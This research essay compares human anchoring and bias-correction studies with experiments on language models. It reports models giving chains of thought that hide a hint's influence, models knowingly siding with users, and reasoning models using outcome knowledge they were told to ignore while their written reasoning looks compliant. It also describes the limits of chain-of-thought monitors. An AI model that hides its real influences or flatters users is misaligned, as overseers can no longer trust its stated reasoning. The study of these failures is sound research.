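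Chapman and Johnson also tracked people's attention. They asked 24 students how much rent they would pay for various flats, each described by its distance from campus, appearance and safety. The students first compared each flat with a much better or much worse one, which acted as the anchor. Each description stayed hidden until the student moved the cursor over it. Students in the control group looked longer at a flat's best feature when the anchor was a good flat (1.61 seconds, against 1.32 when it was bad) and longer at its worst feature when the anchor was bad (1.48 seconds, against 1.29). They were looking longer at what the two flats had in common, and the rents they offered moved towards the anchor. The evidence that attention caused this shift is weaker, because controlling for attention reduced the anchor's effect only slightly.

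Later tests have gone against the theory. Harris and colleagues (2019) ran four experiments using a published test that they treated as a signature of selective accessibility, and a fifth using another method. None produced evidence for it, and FORRT's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks* lists the work as a failed replication. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, people compared a target with an anchor and then named an example from the target's category. The theory predicts that people who have just considered a high price for the average car will be more likely to name an expensive make, but anchors did not have this effect.

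Some psychologists now regard the selective accessibility theory of anchoring as falsified. Harris and colleagues more cautiously concluded that some earlier tests had a shaky theoretical basis, which weakens both their successes and their failures as evidence. Selective accessibility therefore remains a possible but unestablished explanation of anchoring in people. Researchers can test a similar idea more directly in language models because they can restart a model's reasoning from any point.

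### How a hint could nudge a chain of thought

A chain of thought involves many small choices, such as which fact to bring up or whether to reconsider a step. A hint might slightly raise the chance of every choice that favours the hinted answer. Suppose a model produces ten considerations, each either for or against option A, and answers A if at least seven favour it. If each has a 50% chance of favouring A, the model answers A 17% of the time. If a hint towards A raises each chance to 60%, it answers A 38% of the time.

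A reader would struggle to notice the difference because each consideration looks like ordinary reasoning. In this invented example, a chain of thought with seven considerations for A and three against is also only 1.8 times as likely with the hint as without it.

Researchers looked for such nudges in R1-Qwen-14B, a smaller relative of DeepSeek R1. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion in favor of a wrong answer. For each of thirty questions, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They copied its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue 100 times. On a given question, the model might choose the hinted answer 10% of the time with no copied text and 30% of the time after the first eight sentences. Longer openings generally raised the figure further.

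The copied text therefore carried the hint's influence even after the hint was removed. The steady rise is weaker evidence that the hint influenced every step, because the researchers had selected chains of thought that ended at the hinted answer. Longer extracts from almost any argument for A should make A more likely, whether or not a hint prompted the argument. A comparison with unhinted reasoning that reached the same wrong answer would help to separate the hint's effect from the effect of seeing more of an argument for A.

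The researchers also compared how likely the model was to write particular sentences with and without the hint. The sentences that most raised the chance of the hinted answer tended to be ones the hint had made more likely, which supports the nudging account more directly. The researchers suspected that hints usually make modest changes, such as raising a word's probability from 10% to 15%, but had not tested this systematically. Hints also affected whether the model went back to correct a doubtful step, though this did not explain all of the hints' effect.

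The same pattern appeared when a model assessed job applicants. An applicant's ethnicity and gender changed how often the model wrote that the person was "too senior for a mid-level role", and whether it then pointed out the value of seniority. These remarks affected the final assessment, but a recruiter reading just one assessment would see only a sensible comment about experience.

Other models were poor at spotting the problem. In informal tests, a much smaller model found no fault with the hinted reasoning, and even leading models often agreed with it, although they could easily answer the question on their own. A simple word-counting classifier did somewhat better, distinguishing hinted from unhinted reasoning with 65% to 75% accuracy. Words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "maybe" were less common in the hinted reasoning.

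Readers of a chain of thought detect the use of a hint much better when the model needs the hint to answer. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, METR, which evaluates AI models, took mathematics problems that models had got wrong in all ten attempts and added clues about the answers. OpenAI's o3 then read the resulting chains of thought without seeing the clues. It identified 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. Detection was about as good for simple clues that a model could understand without writing anything down, though models often failed to acknowledge these clues.

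The design probably made clue use easier to detect. The cases without clues used problems that the models could sometimes solve, so o3 may have inferred some clue use from the difficulty of the problem. But the contrast with nudging is plausible. If a model can't solve a problem and takes the answer from a clue, its reasoning will have a gap where the solution should be. There may be no such gap when a model is nudged toward one of four options, because it can often find a reasonable argument for the hinted one.

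Nudging is also limited to hints the model can interpret without written reasoning, since it must recognize which sentences favour the hinted answer. This is easy when the hint says "the answer is A", but not when the hint takes several steps to decipher. When clues were too hard for the models to use without a chain of thought, METR found only three cases out of 21,272 in which the text plausibly omitted both the clue and the steps for working it out.

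### Incomplete and unfaithful accounts

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* distinguishes incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones, and this distinction fits nudged reasoning well. The woman's explanation of her estimate is incomplete because it leaves out what made her think of the map. It would be unfaithful if she had guessed a number close to 3,000 and thought of the map only afterwards. A hint test would score both explanations the same.

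The paper treats its results from repeated sampling as a sign that many omissions are cases of incompleteness. Its authors generated 128 responses to each hinted question. If *n* of these follow the hint and *c* of those acknowledge it, the chance that a random selection of *k* contains at least one acknowledgement is:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. If 5 of 100 responses acknowledge the hint, the chance of drawing at least one of those 5 is 5% in a random sample of one response and 59% in a sample of 16.

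According to the paper, this chance should rise with *k* if omissions reflect incompleteness and stay flat if they reflect unfaithfulness. But it has to rise for any question on which the model acknowledges the hint in only some responses, so a model that deliberately hid the hint 95% of the time would also show a rise.

The rise does show how acknowledgements are spread across questions. Suppose two models each acknowledge a hint in 10% of responses. If the first does so 10% of the time on every question, 16 responses per question will include at least one acknowledgement on about 81% of questions, which shows that it can name the hint on most of them. If the second always acknowledges the hint on a tenth of the questions and never on the rest, that share stays at 10%.

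Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to make mistakes. The accuracy figures for this paper's judge imply that it wrongly found an acknowledgement in about 11% of the passages that lacked one. If such errors were independent, at least one would appear in 16 responses about 83% of the time, even if the model never acknowledged the hint. The errors were probably less common for the black-square and metadata hints, whose results barely rose with more samples. But a judge can easily mistake a mention of the professor hint for an acknowledgement, so the small Gemma model's figure of nearly 90% may be too high. The judge also missed many real acknowledgements, which would have lowered the figure.

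Requiring at least one acknowledgement across many samples is therefore a fair test of whether a model can name a hint, provided the judge is accurate. It is too lenient for deciding whether to trust a single explanation. An acknowledgement in one of 16 responses to a question would not prove that the hint influenced the other 15 in the same way.

The paper has better evidence that reasoning can carry a hint's influence without naming it. It compares the probability of the hinted answer when the researchers change only the question or only the reasoning:

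direct effect = P(hinted question, original reasoning) − P(plain question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = P(plain question, hinted reasoning) − P(plain question, original reasoning)

The original reasoning is what the model wrote without the hint, and the hinted reasoning is what it wrote when the hint was present. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 10% when it is shown the question without the hint, along with the original reasoning. If adding the hint to the question while keeping the original reasoning raises this to 25%, the direct effect is 15 percentage points. If the researchers instead leave the question unchanged and substitute the hinted reasoning, and the probability rises from 10% to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points.

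With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, although the models did not acknowledge the hint in their reasoning. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata hint, which gives the answer outright, and the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares. So the black squares, which people would be least likely to count as a reason, worked mainly by changing the reasons the model wrote down.

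An indirect effect shows that the text can influence the answer, but not that the text is a candid account of how the model reached it. If a model chose A immediately and then wrote a persuasive case for it, inserting that case into another prompt would also make A more likely.

Two further tests gave mixed results. In one, the researchers replaced the chain of thought with three dots but left the hint in the prompt. With the professor hint, the replacement changed the answer in roughly 20% to 40% of cases for a Llama model with three billion parameters, and usually in less than 20% for the other two models. Most of the time, the models still reached the hinted answer without the chain of thought.

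In the other test, the researchers retrained a model to forget one reasoning step at a time. They counted the reasoning as faithful if forgetting any step changed the answer the model gave without a chain of thought. The same Llama model passed in at least half of the usable cases, but this test too requires only one step to change the answer. With the professor hint, forgetting a step also changed 2% to 3% of the model's answers to other questions. If each of ten steps had a 2.5% chance of changing the answer as a side effect, about 22% of cases would pass for that reason alone.

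The researchers also used the logit lens to search for the hint inside the models. This method translates a model's intermediate activity into the words that activity makes most likely at that point. Even when the text never mentioned the professor, words such as "Stanford" surfaced internally near the word "answer", at transitions such as "however" and at the start of numbered steps. A hint that nudges reasoning would probably act at such points. However, the researchers examined only places where these words had surfaced, so the result does not establish that the hint changed what the model wrote there.

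### Considering the opposite

If an anchor or hint makes supporting reasons come to mind too easily, looking for reasons against it is a natural remedy. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, tested this remedy in two experiments with 150 participants, one on how people evaluate new evidence on social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They prompted people to consider the opposite either with an explicit instruction or with materials that made opposite possibilities more noticeable. In both experiments, this reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

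Telling people to be unbiased may motivate them, but it does not supply the evidence they have overlooked. Someone who has thought only of good reasons for her view may already believe she is being fair. Considering the opposite gives her a specific task, such as asking whether she would have found a study's methods convincing if its results had gone the other way.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested whether thinking of reasons against an anchor reduces its influence. An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 car mechanics and dealers in Germany. He told some of them he thought it should sell for 2,800 marks, and others 5,000. He asked each expert whether that price was too high or too low, and then what the car was worth. Before the last question, he told half of the experts that a friend thought the 2,800-mark price was too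 low or the 5,000-mark price too high, and asked them for reasons against the price they had heard.

Without this request, experts who heard the higher price valued the car at 3,563 marks on average, and those who heard the lower price valued it at 2,520. With it, the averages were 3,130 and 2,783. The gap fell by two-thirds, from 1,043 marks to 347. Some of the reduction may have come from the friend's opinion, which was itself a reason to move away from the suggested price.

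Other experiments avoided this problem by asking for reasons without mentioning anyone's opinion. Chapman and Johnson gave students an anchor of 30% or 70%, then asked how likely it was that the United States would send troops to the former Yugoslavia. In another experiment, students estimated a Republican's chance of winning the 1996 presidential election after treating the last two digits of their social security number as a percentage. Mussweiler and colleagues gave students anchors of 20% and 80% when asking about the prospects of two German politicians. The table shows how strongly the anchor affected estimates in each experiment.

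| Experiment | Measure of the anchor's effect | No reasons | Reasons that fit the anchor | Reasons against the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a car (60 experts) | Gap in marks | 1,043 | Not tested | 347 |
| Troops (159 students) | Gap in percentage points | 24.0 | 17.3 | 6.2 |
| US election (190 students) | Change in estimate per point of anchor | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| German politicians (31 students) | Gap in standard deviations | 0.76 | 1.56 | −0.38 |

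Giving reasons against the anchor reduced its effect in every experiment. In Chapman and Johnson's experiments, giving reasons that fitted the anchor did not increase its effect, as selective accessibility predicts if people have already thought of those reasons. In the German experiment by Mussweiler and colleagues, giving such reasons roughly doubled the effect. The results may differ because Chapman and Johnson asked for one reason, while Mussweiler and colleagues asked for three, so the German students may have had to think of new ones.

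The negative figure in the last row suggests overcorrection. Students who had considered 80% and then argued against the outcome gave lower estimates than students who had considered 20% and then argued for it. With only about ten students in each group, the size of this reversal is uncertain. But the arguments shifted estimates by a similar amount whichever anchor came first, so they probably added a second, opposing influence instead of weakening the anchor's.

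Mussweiler and colleagues claim that people can reduce a bias by considering the opposite, even if they don't know the bias's direction or size. But the experimenters told participants which side to argue, which gave them the direction. Size also matters, because three arguments may push an estimate too far when one would have been enough. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that the strategy can also distort a judgment that was already accurate.

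The experiments on people do not show whether the strategy would help language models. Luo and colleagues' instruction to ignore the user's opinion is closer to telling people to be unbiased, and Kraishan's instruction was to restate every number, not to give reasons against any of them. A direct test would be to ask a model for the strongest reasons against the hinted option before it answers. The same request would also have to be made without the hint, because arguing against an option may make a model less likely to choose it even when there is no hint.

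Suppose a model chooses A on 10% of questions without a hint and on 40% with a hint toward A. After it argues against A, those rates fall to 2% and 30%. The model now chooses A a quarter less often when given the hint, but the hint's effect has barely changed, from 30 percentage points to 28. If the rate with the hint had instead fallen to 4%, the hint would have lost nearly all its effect. Even then, the chain of thought might never acknowledge the hint, because a model can find good arguments against A without identifying what made A attractive.

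## Ignoring information compared with never seeing it

Arguing against an anchor adds a second influence to counter the first. A more ambitious remedy is to disregard the information and judge as if it had never come up. Courts ask this of jurors who have heard inadmissible evidence, and Luo and colleagues asked it of models by telling them to ignore a user's opinion. A person or model that succeeds returns to the blinded baseline, the answer they would have given without the information.

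### A reminder that reversed an influence

People sometimes go past that baseline even when nobody has asked them to correct anything. In *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*, Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) had 83 students listen to ten tones, classify each as high or low, and write down the word that came before it. Some students heard four words that meant friendly or helpful, and others heard four that meant dishonourable. The students then heard a story about a research assistant who gives exam questions to a friend who has already failed once. Listeners can see this as helpful or dishonest.

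Just before the story, half of the students answered questions about the tone task, such as how many of the words were adjectives. The table shows how likeable the students rated Thomas on a nine-point scale.

| | After friendly words | After dishonourable words |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder of the words | 6.10 | 4.95 |
| Reminder of the words | 5.60 | 6.95 |

The ratings moved towards the meaning of the words without the reminder and away from it with the reminder, although the reminder did not mention bias. When the researchers probed the students afterwards, only two suggested that the words might have influenced them, and the researchers excluded those two from the analysis. If the others were correcting for the words, they did not report it.

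Strack and colleagues had not predicted the reversal, and they found it in groups of about 20 students. When students described Thomas in their own words, the reminder removed the difference between the groups but did not reverse it.

Their explanation is that people can correct a judgment in two ways. They can work it out again from information that the influence has not affected, or they can keep the judgment and adjust the answer they give. The students had little unaffected information, because the words had probably changed how they understood Thomas's behaviour. They therefore had to adjust their answers by guessing how much the words had influenced them. The reminder raised ratings by 2.0 points after dishonourable words but lowered them by only 0.5 after friendly ones, so students may have suspected the unpleasant words more. The experiment had no group without such words, so we cannot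 tell how much each group overcorrected.

People also overshoot when they have information unaffected by what they are trying to ignore. *Overcorrection* describes a study of two job candidates. Both had two positive letters of recommendation, and one also had a negative letter that later turned out to be irrelevant. Without that letter, the candidates were equal on paper, but participants rated the one who had briefly had it as better.

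### Correcting by a theory of the bias

The psychologists Duane Wegener and Richard Petty built these observations into the flexible correction model. According to *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998), people correct when they look for possible biases, find one, have a theory of its direction and size, and are willing and able to adjust by that amount. Most of these conditions resemble Wilson and Brekke's. The model's distinctive claim is that people correct for the bias they believe they have, whether or not it exists.

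A judge with a wrong theory can therefore create a bias or increase an existing one, as well as correct too little or too much. In the formula for Ms. Green's corrected rating, *y* + *b* − *e*, *b* is the real influence and *e* is her estimate of it. When *b* is 0 and *e* is 2, the correction creates a bias of −2. When *b* is 2 and *e* is −1, because the judge has the direction wrong, the correction increases the bias from 2 to 3.

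Petty and colleagues created a bias where none had existed in an experiment with 56 students at Ohio State University. The students read a speech in favour of compulsory final-year exams, by a speaker who had either praised the students or compared them unfavourably with those at the University of Michigan. Some read that the exams might begin the next year, which gave them a reason to read closely. Others read that the exams were ten years away and had to memorize a seven-digit number while reading.

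Among students who received no instruction, the distracted ones favoured the exams much more after hearing the pleasant speaker than the insulting one, with average scores of 12.1 and 6.0. The speaker made little difference to the attentive students, who averaged 9.0 and 8.4, so they had almost nothing to correct. When the researchers asked students not to let their feelings about the speaker affect them, both groups made similar adjustments. The attentive students then found the insulting speaker more persuasive than the pleasant one.

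The size of that reversal is uncertain because each group had only about seven students. About halfway through the study, Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State team, and Petty and colleagues analysed the later sessions separately. Students in those sessions reported trying less hard to ignore their feelings about the speaker, who had worked at Michigan, and the instruction had no effect on them. This is a plausible example of people who know about an influence and don't care to remove it.

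An earlier experiment with 120 students distinguished correcting for an influence from thinking harder. The instruction removed the effect of the speaker's likeability but did not make students better at telling strong arguments from weak ones. If reasoning models are similar, a model may weigh the arguments carefully in a long chain of thought without trying to correct for a hint.

### Naming the bias

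If people correct only for biases they have identified, a general appeal to be fair should do little to reduce bias. Axt, Casola and Nosek tested this in seven experiments with more than 7,000 participants, reported in *Reducing Social Judgment Biases May Require Identifying the Potential Source of Bias* (2018). Participants selected applicants for an honour society based on their academic records. The applicants also differed in attractiveness and in whether they belonged to the participant's own group, neither of which should have mattered.

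Asking participants to avoid one of these biases reduced it slightly. The correlation between receiving the request and showing less bias was 0.095 for the named bias, equivalent to roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, and 0.006 for the bias the request did not mention. Most of the named bias therefore remained. Warning people about bias in general, or about many possible biases at once, did not consistently help.

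Earlier work by Axt (2017), in *The Impact of Awareness on Reducing Social Bias in Behavior*, suggests that telling people about a source of bias reduces it more than asking them to be fair. Four established methods of reducing favouritism towards attractive applicants all worked, and each one both pointed out that applicants differed in attractiveness and asked people to be fair. When Axt tested these two parts separately, only pointing out the difference reduced the bias.

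In *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment*, Roy, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) then asked researchers around the world for better methods. They tested 30 entries on a similar task, in four rounds with more than 20,000 participants. Each participant judged 64 applicants using two grade averages, an interview score, the quality of their letters and a photograph. The rules barred entries from mentioning attractiveness or changing the task, so no entry could name the bias or remove the photograph.

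Most entries failed. Among the few that worked, the clearest successes gave people concrete criteria or a rule for deciding. In the second round, participants judged 67.8% of applicants correctly without any help (about 21 errors each) and 80.3% correctly with an entry called the Two-Out-of-Three Rule (about 13 errors). A measure of how much more leniently participants treated attractive applicants also fell, from 0.12 to 0.02.

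Unlike a warning, such a rule leaves people with less to correct afterwards, because someone who decides by a formula that uses only grades, interviews and letters has little need to consult the photograph. Such a formula is the closest an entry could come to blinding under the contest's rules.

### Jurors, hindsight and pretending not to know

One of the failed entries was a standard instruction of the kind judges give to juries. It had no reliable effect on accuracy or favouritism. This is weak evidence about real trials, because the entry could not specify which information participants should disregard. But Roy and colleagues note that in most studies, instructions to disregard specific information increased its influence.

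Jurors do not always correct in proportion, either. Strack and colleagues describe a 1980 simulated trial by Hatvany and Strack in which jurors learned that a piece of evidence was invalid. They corrected their verdicts more when the evidence had pointed to the defendant's guilt than when it had pointed to her innocence. *Flexible Corrections of Juror Judgments* (Wegener, Kerr and colleagues, 2000) applies the flexible correction model to jury instructions. The model can explain this result if jurors believe that incriminating evidence influences them more.

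People also find it hard to set aside knowledge of an outcome. Bernstein and colleagues (2011) describe hindsight bias as the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overestimate how likely it was. *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation* (Mazor, Firestone and Phillips, 2026) cites experiments in which asking people to overcome the bias did not remove it.

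Their own experiments show that people can nevertheless imitate ignorance well. They had 1,001 adults play Battleship or Hangman, sometimes showing them the solution and asking them to play as though they could not see it. In Battleship, players needed an average of 15.8 guesses when pretending and 16.1 in real games. Other participants watched replays of both games and could not tell which players were pretending.

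Pretenders imitated poorly when they had to know what would have come to mind if they had not known the answer. In one Hangman puzzle, players had to complete the name of a fruit whose second, fourth and sixth letters were A. Of those who did not know the answer, 90% guessed B or N, presumably thinking of "banana". Of the pretenders who knew the answer was "papaya", only 29% did. Many avoided P, apparently because they realized papaya was hard to guess, but they did not realize how readily they would have thought of banana.

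Mazor and colleagues conclude that people pretend by consulting a simplified model of their own minds. As with a naive theory of bias, people cannot check this model against what they would really have done. A simple statistical classifier picked out the pretender in 72% of pairs of Battleship games, while human observers watching replays managed 51%, about what guessing would produce. A chain of thought that looks as if the model ignored a hint may be equally poor evidence that it did.

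### Telling models to ignore race and gender

Researchers can find out what a model would have answered had it never seen a piece of information, which they cannot do for a Hangman player. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, used this to measure how well models ignore information. They adapted 65 scenarios in which someone must make a decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and "yes" is always the better outcome for that person. Each scenario had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, for a total of 520. Another version of each scenario left out race and gender and used "they".

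Christian and Mazor tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. Both models had to answer with a single word, so the study measured correction, not acknowledgement. For each answer, they recorded the log-odds of "yes", which is 0 when "yes" and "no" are equally likely and rises by 1 each time the odds of "yes" grow by a factor of about 2.7. The distance from the blinded baseline is the absolute difference between this score and the score for the version without race or gender. The table gives the average distances.

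| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a version with race and gender removed, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

With no instruction, seeing race and gender typically raised or lowered GPT-4.1's odds of "yes" by a factor of about 47 compared with its blinded odds. This would not always change the answer, since odds of a million to one can shrink by that factor and still leave "yes" almost certain. Every instruction increased the difference from the blinded odds, typically to a factor of about 10,000 when GPT-4.1 had to say what it would have decided without the information.

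The same instructions mostly reduced the difference between groups, but both models still favoured Black people under the first three instructions in the table, and Qwen still favoured women under some of those. After the models received the redacted version, Christian and Mazor could no longer detect a consistent bias for race or gender.

These results are compatible because group bias compares different people's scores, while the distance compares each person's score with the score the same person gets when race and gender are left out. Suppose a model gives a loan applicant a score of 1 when given neither the applicant's race nor gender.

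| | Score for a man | Score for a woman | Difference between them | Average distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Told to ignore gender | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

The instruction makes the model treat the man and the woman alike, but also makes it far more willing to lend to either. In the experiment, both models similarly leaned more towards "yes" when told to ignore race and gender than when blinded to them. Biases can also cancel across scenarios. A model that favours men for loans and women for scholarships may show no gender bias on average, even though gender affects every decision it makes.

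In some scenarios the bias reversed. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 by default favoured men of all four racial groups, by an average of 0.67 points. When asked for the decision it would have made without knowing the applicant's gender, it favoured women by 1.95 points. In terms of odds, the advantage went from about two to one for men to about seven to one for women. In the same scenario, Qwen slightly favoured women by default, by 0.22 points, but favoured men by 1.19 points when told not to discriminate.

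This behavior is consistent with overcorrection, as was that of Strack and colleagues' students, whose judgments shifted away from the words they had heard. It does not establish that the models misjudged the size of their own bias. They may have responded to the word "gender" in the instruction, or learned from human text how people who are trying to be fair tend to answer. Kraishan had the same difficulty explaining reversed biases.

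### The effect of the instruction itself

Some of the extra distance may have nothing to do with race or gender. Asking a model what it would have decided, rather than what it decides, may change its answer even when the scenario doesn't mention race or gender. An evaluator also has to test the instruction on scenarios that leave out this information, as with a request to argue against a hinted option.

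Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, made this comparison for models that grade written work. The models scored texts from 0 to 5. In some runs, the prompt said that the text was a revision and gave a low score, supposedly from an earlier attempt but actually random. This score lowered the average grades given by seven of the eight models. The researchers then tried two instructions on GPT-4.1, using a single summary.

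| Instruction | Without an earlier score | With an earlier score | Effect of the earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Disregard earlier scores | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |
| Analyse each criterion step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |

The warning made the model grade more generously but did not reduce the earlier score's influence. In runs with an earlier score, it raised the grade from 3.82 to 4.04, about halfway back to the original 4.25. It raised the grade by just as much when there was no earlier score to disregard. An evaluator who looked only at the runs with an earlier score would therefore wrongly conclude that the warning had worked.

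The warning worked better on another task, in which GPT-4.1 checked whether marketing messages followed the rules. For 219 messages, a wrong label from an earlier check reduced its accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, its accuracy was 74% whether or not it saw the wrong label. However, of the 163 messages it classified correctly with the warning and no label, it misclassified seven when the label was present, so an unchanged average does not show that the label had no influence on individual judgments.

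Ignoring a source entirely is a poor remedy when the source is often right. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), models used an incomplete record to check whether documents were still current. They caught fewer outdated documents when the record wrongly listed a document as in force, and also when it included only a true statement that it listed no replacement. A model that ignored such a record would avoid the effect of the gaps, but it would also lose the record's correct information.

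### Consulting a copy that never saw the information

Christian and Mazor also gave their two models a tool for finding out what they would have answered without the information. The tool sent a question to a fresh copy of the same model that had no access to the conversation. A model asked to ignore an applicant's race could describe the applicant to the copy without mentioning race, read the copy's answer and then give its own. Christian and Mazor call this self-calling.

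The models used the tool selectively but not very often. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen called it in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. When told not to discriminate, neither used it in more than about 1% of cases. They also didn't always blind the copy fully. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 never stated either to the copy, but a third of its messages revealed the person's gender through pronouns such as "he" or "she", as did 78% of Qwen's. Sometimes a model left out the question, as if the copy could see the rest of the conversation.

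To find out what models do with a properly blinded answer, Christian and Mazor wrote the blinded messages to the copy themselves and placed its "yes" or "no" in the conversation. Both models mostly adopted the copy's answer. Their answers were closer to the blinded baseline than when they had no instruction, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

This success is partly built in, since a model that repeats the copy's answer will match the copy. An organization that wanted blinded decisions could get them more cheaply by using the copy's answer and never showing the full file to a second model. Self-calling adds a record that anyone can read, showing what the model told the copy, what the copy answered and whether the model followed that answer.

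That record was most informative in tests of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as roommates arguing about washing up, with an account from each side. The model always saw both accounts in full. Only their order and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed, so a model that judged the dispute on its merits should have backed the same account whichever was the user's.

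Qwen favoured the user's side in all 60 disputes, and the label "my side" moved its score by 16.1 points on average. The label moved GPT-4.1's score by an average of 9.3 points, though GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of disputes. Three instructions barely helped Qwen, whose average shift stayed above 11 points. Two of them reduced GPT-4.1's bias to between 2.5 and 6.6 points. The third, which told it not to be sycophantic, reversed the bias to 5.9 points against the user.

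Christian and Mazor then showed the models the verdict of a copy that knew the two parties only by letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". The bias became much smaller but did not disappear. GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of the verdicts that favoured the user and 76% of those that did not. For Qwen, the figures were 94% and 89%. (The overall rate given for Qwen, 85%, is lower than both of these, so at least one of the three must be wrong.)

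They interpret the difference as evidence that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. A person who undercorrects for a bias may not know what they would have thought without it, but these models could see that answer, so they don't have the same excuse. It is less clear whether they overrode it on purpose. GPT-4.1 also rejected 17% of the verdicts that favoured the user, so most of its disagreement with the copy needs another explanation. A model might also reject a verdict because the user's account seems more convincing when it is labelled as the user's. It would then know that it was disagreeing with the copy, but not that the label was the reason.

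### Measuring influence without asking for a report

An evaluator can rerun a model, though not a person, without a piece of information. Comparing the two runs measures how much the information changed a particular loan decision or exam answer, regardless of the model's stated reasons.

Evaluators can then use the measured shift in the odds to check what the model says. If acknowledgements track real influence, they should become more common as the shift grows, and an evaluator can test this by sorting questions by the size of the shift. An evaluator can also test a model's claim that it is setting a professor's opinion aside, by comparing its answers with those it gives when no professor appears. In Petty and colleagues' experiment, nobody could check whether a student who said she had tried to ignore the speaker had succeeded, and even students who received no instruction to do so said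 that they had tried fairly hard.

However, the evaluator must know what to remove. Axt and colleagues' work suggests that people correct, if at all, only for the bias someone has named. Blinding is just as specific, since a version without race and gender still contains any other detail that sways the model. A name or a school may also reveal what the redaction was meant to hide. Redaction can also change more than intended, since replacing "she" with "they" changes the wording as well as the information. Some of the default distances in Christian and Mazor's results may reflect this change in wording.

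The blinded answer shows what the model would have said without the information, which is a good standard only if the information should not affect the answer. Removing a patient's sex from a medical file, for example, would often make the diagnosis worse.

GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B were also not the strongest models of their time, and neither reasoned in writing before giving the answers Christian and Mazor measured. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on stronger models. The researchers gave nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only what was known before January 2023. The events in 201 of the questions happened before any of the models finished training, so the models had probably read about the outcomes. The events in the other 276 happened afterwards.

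Li and colleagues scored each forecast by its squared error, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for something that happens scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If the models had ignored what they knew, they should have done about equally well on both sets of questions, because human forecasters who made their predictions at the time found the two sets about equally hard. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in scores.

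Step-by-step reasoning did not remove the gap either, and the three reasoning models had a larger gap than the other six (0.097 against 0.067). They may have remembered more outcomes and so had more to suppress. An automated check found that 98.8% of their chains of thought contained no reference to anything after the cutoff date. Someone reading them would have concluded that the models had followed the instruction, but the models' accuracy showed that they were still using what they had been told to ignore.

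Evaluators also can't test for this kind of influence by rerunning the prompt without the information, because they can delete a hint from a prompt but not an election result from a trained model. Li and colleagues therefore had to compare one set of questions with another. They showed that knowledge of the outcomes improved the forecasts overall, but they couldn't tell which forecasts it had changed. They advise testing forecasting only on events that happened after the models' training ended.

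## Explanations given afterwards: swapped photographs and inserted thoughts

When a chain of thought contains no trace of an influence, an evaluator can still ask the model afterwards why it gave its answer. Psychologists have asked people such questions for decades, but they can rarely tell whether a particular reply is true. Nisbett and Wilson knew that an item's position had affected their shoppers as a group, but they couldn't tell which shoppers it had affected. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a card trick to get people to explain a choice they did not make.

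### Reasons for the wrong face

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After six of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of those cases, he used a hidden second card to hand over the photograph they had not chosen.

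Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) when they happened. Adding the swaps they identified in an interview afterwards brought the total to no more than 26%. They noticed more when they had unlimited time to choose, but it made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. In an earlier computer version with male faces, participants missed 63% of the swaps, even though eye tracking confirmed that they looked at the pictures both while choosing and while giving reasons.

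Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Some of the reasons people gave could only refer to the substitute, as when someone who picked a blond woman cites the dark hair of the woman in the substitute photograph. Others could only refer to the original, as when someone praises the smile of a woman who looks solemn in the photograph they are holding. Many would fit either face. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap judged those explanations to be as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices.

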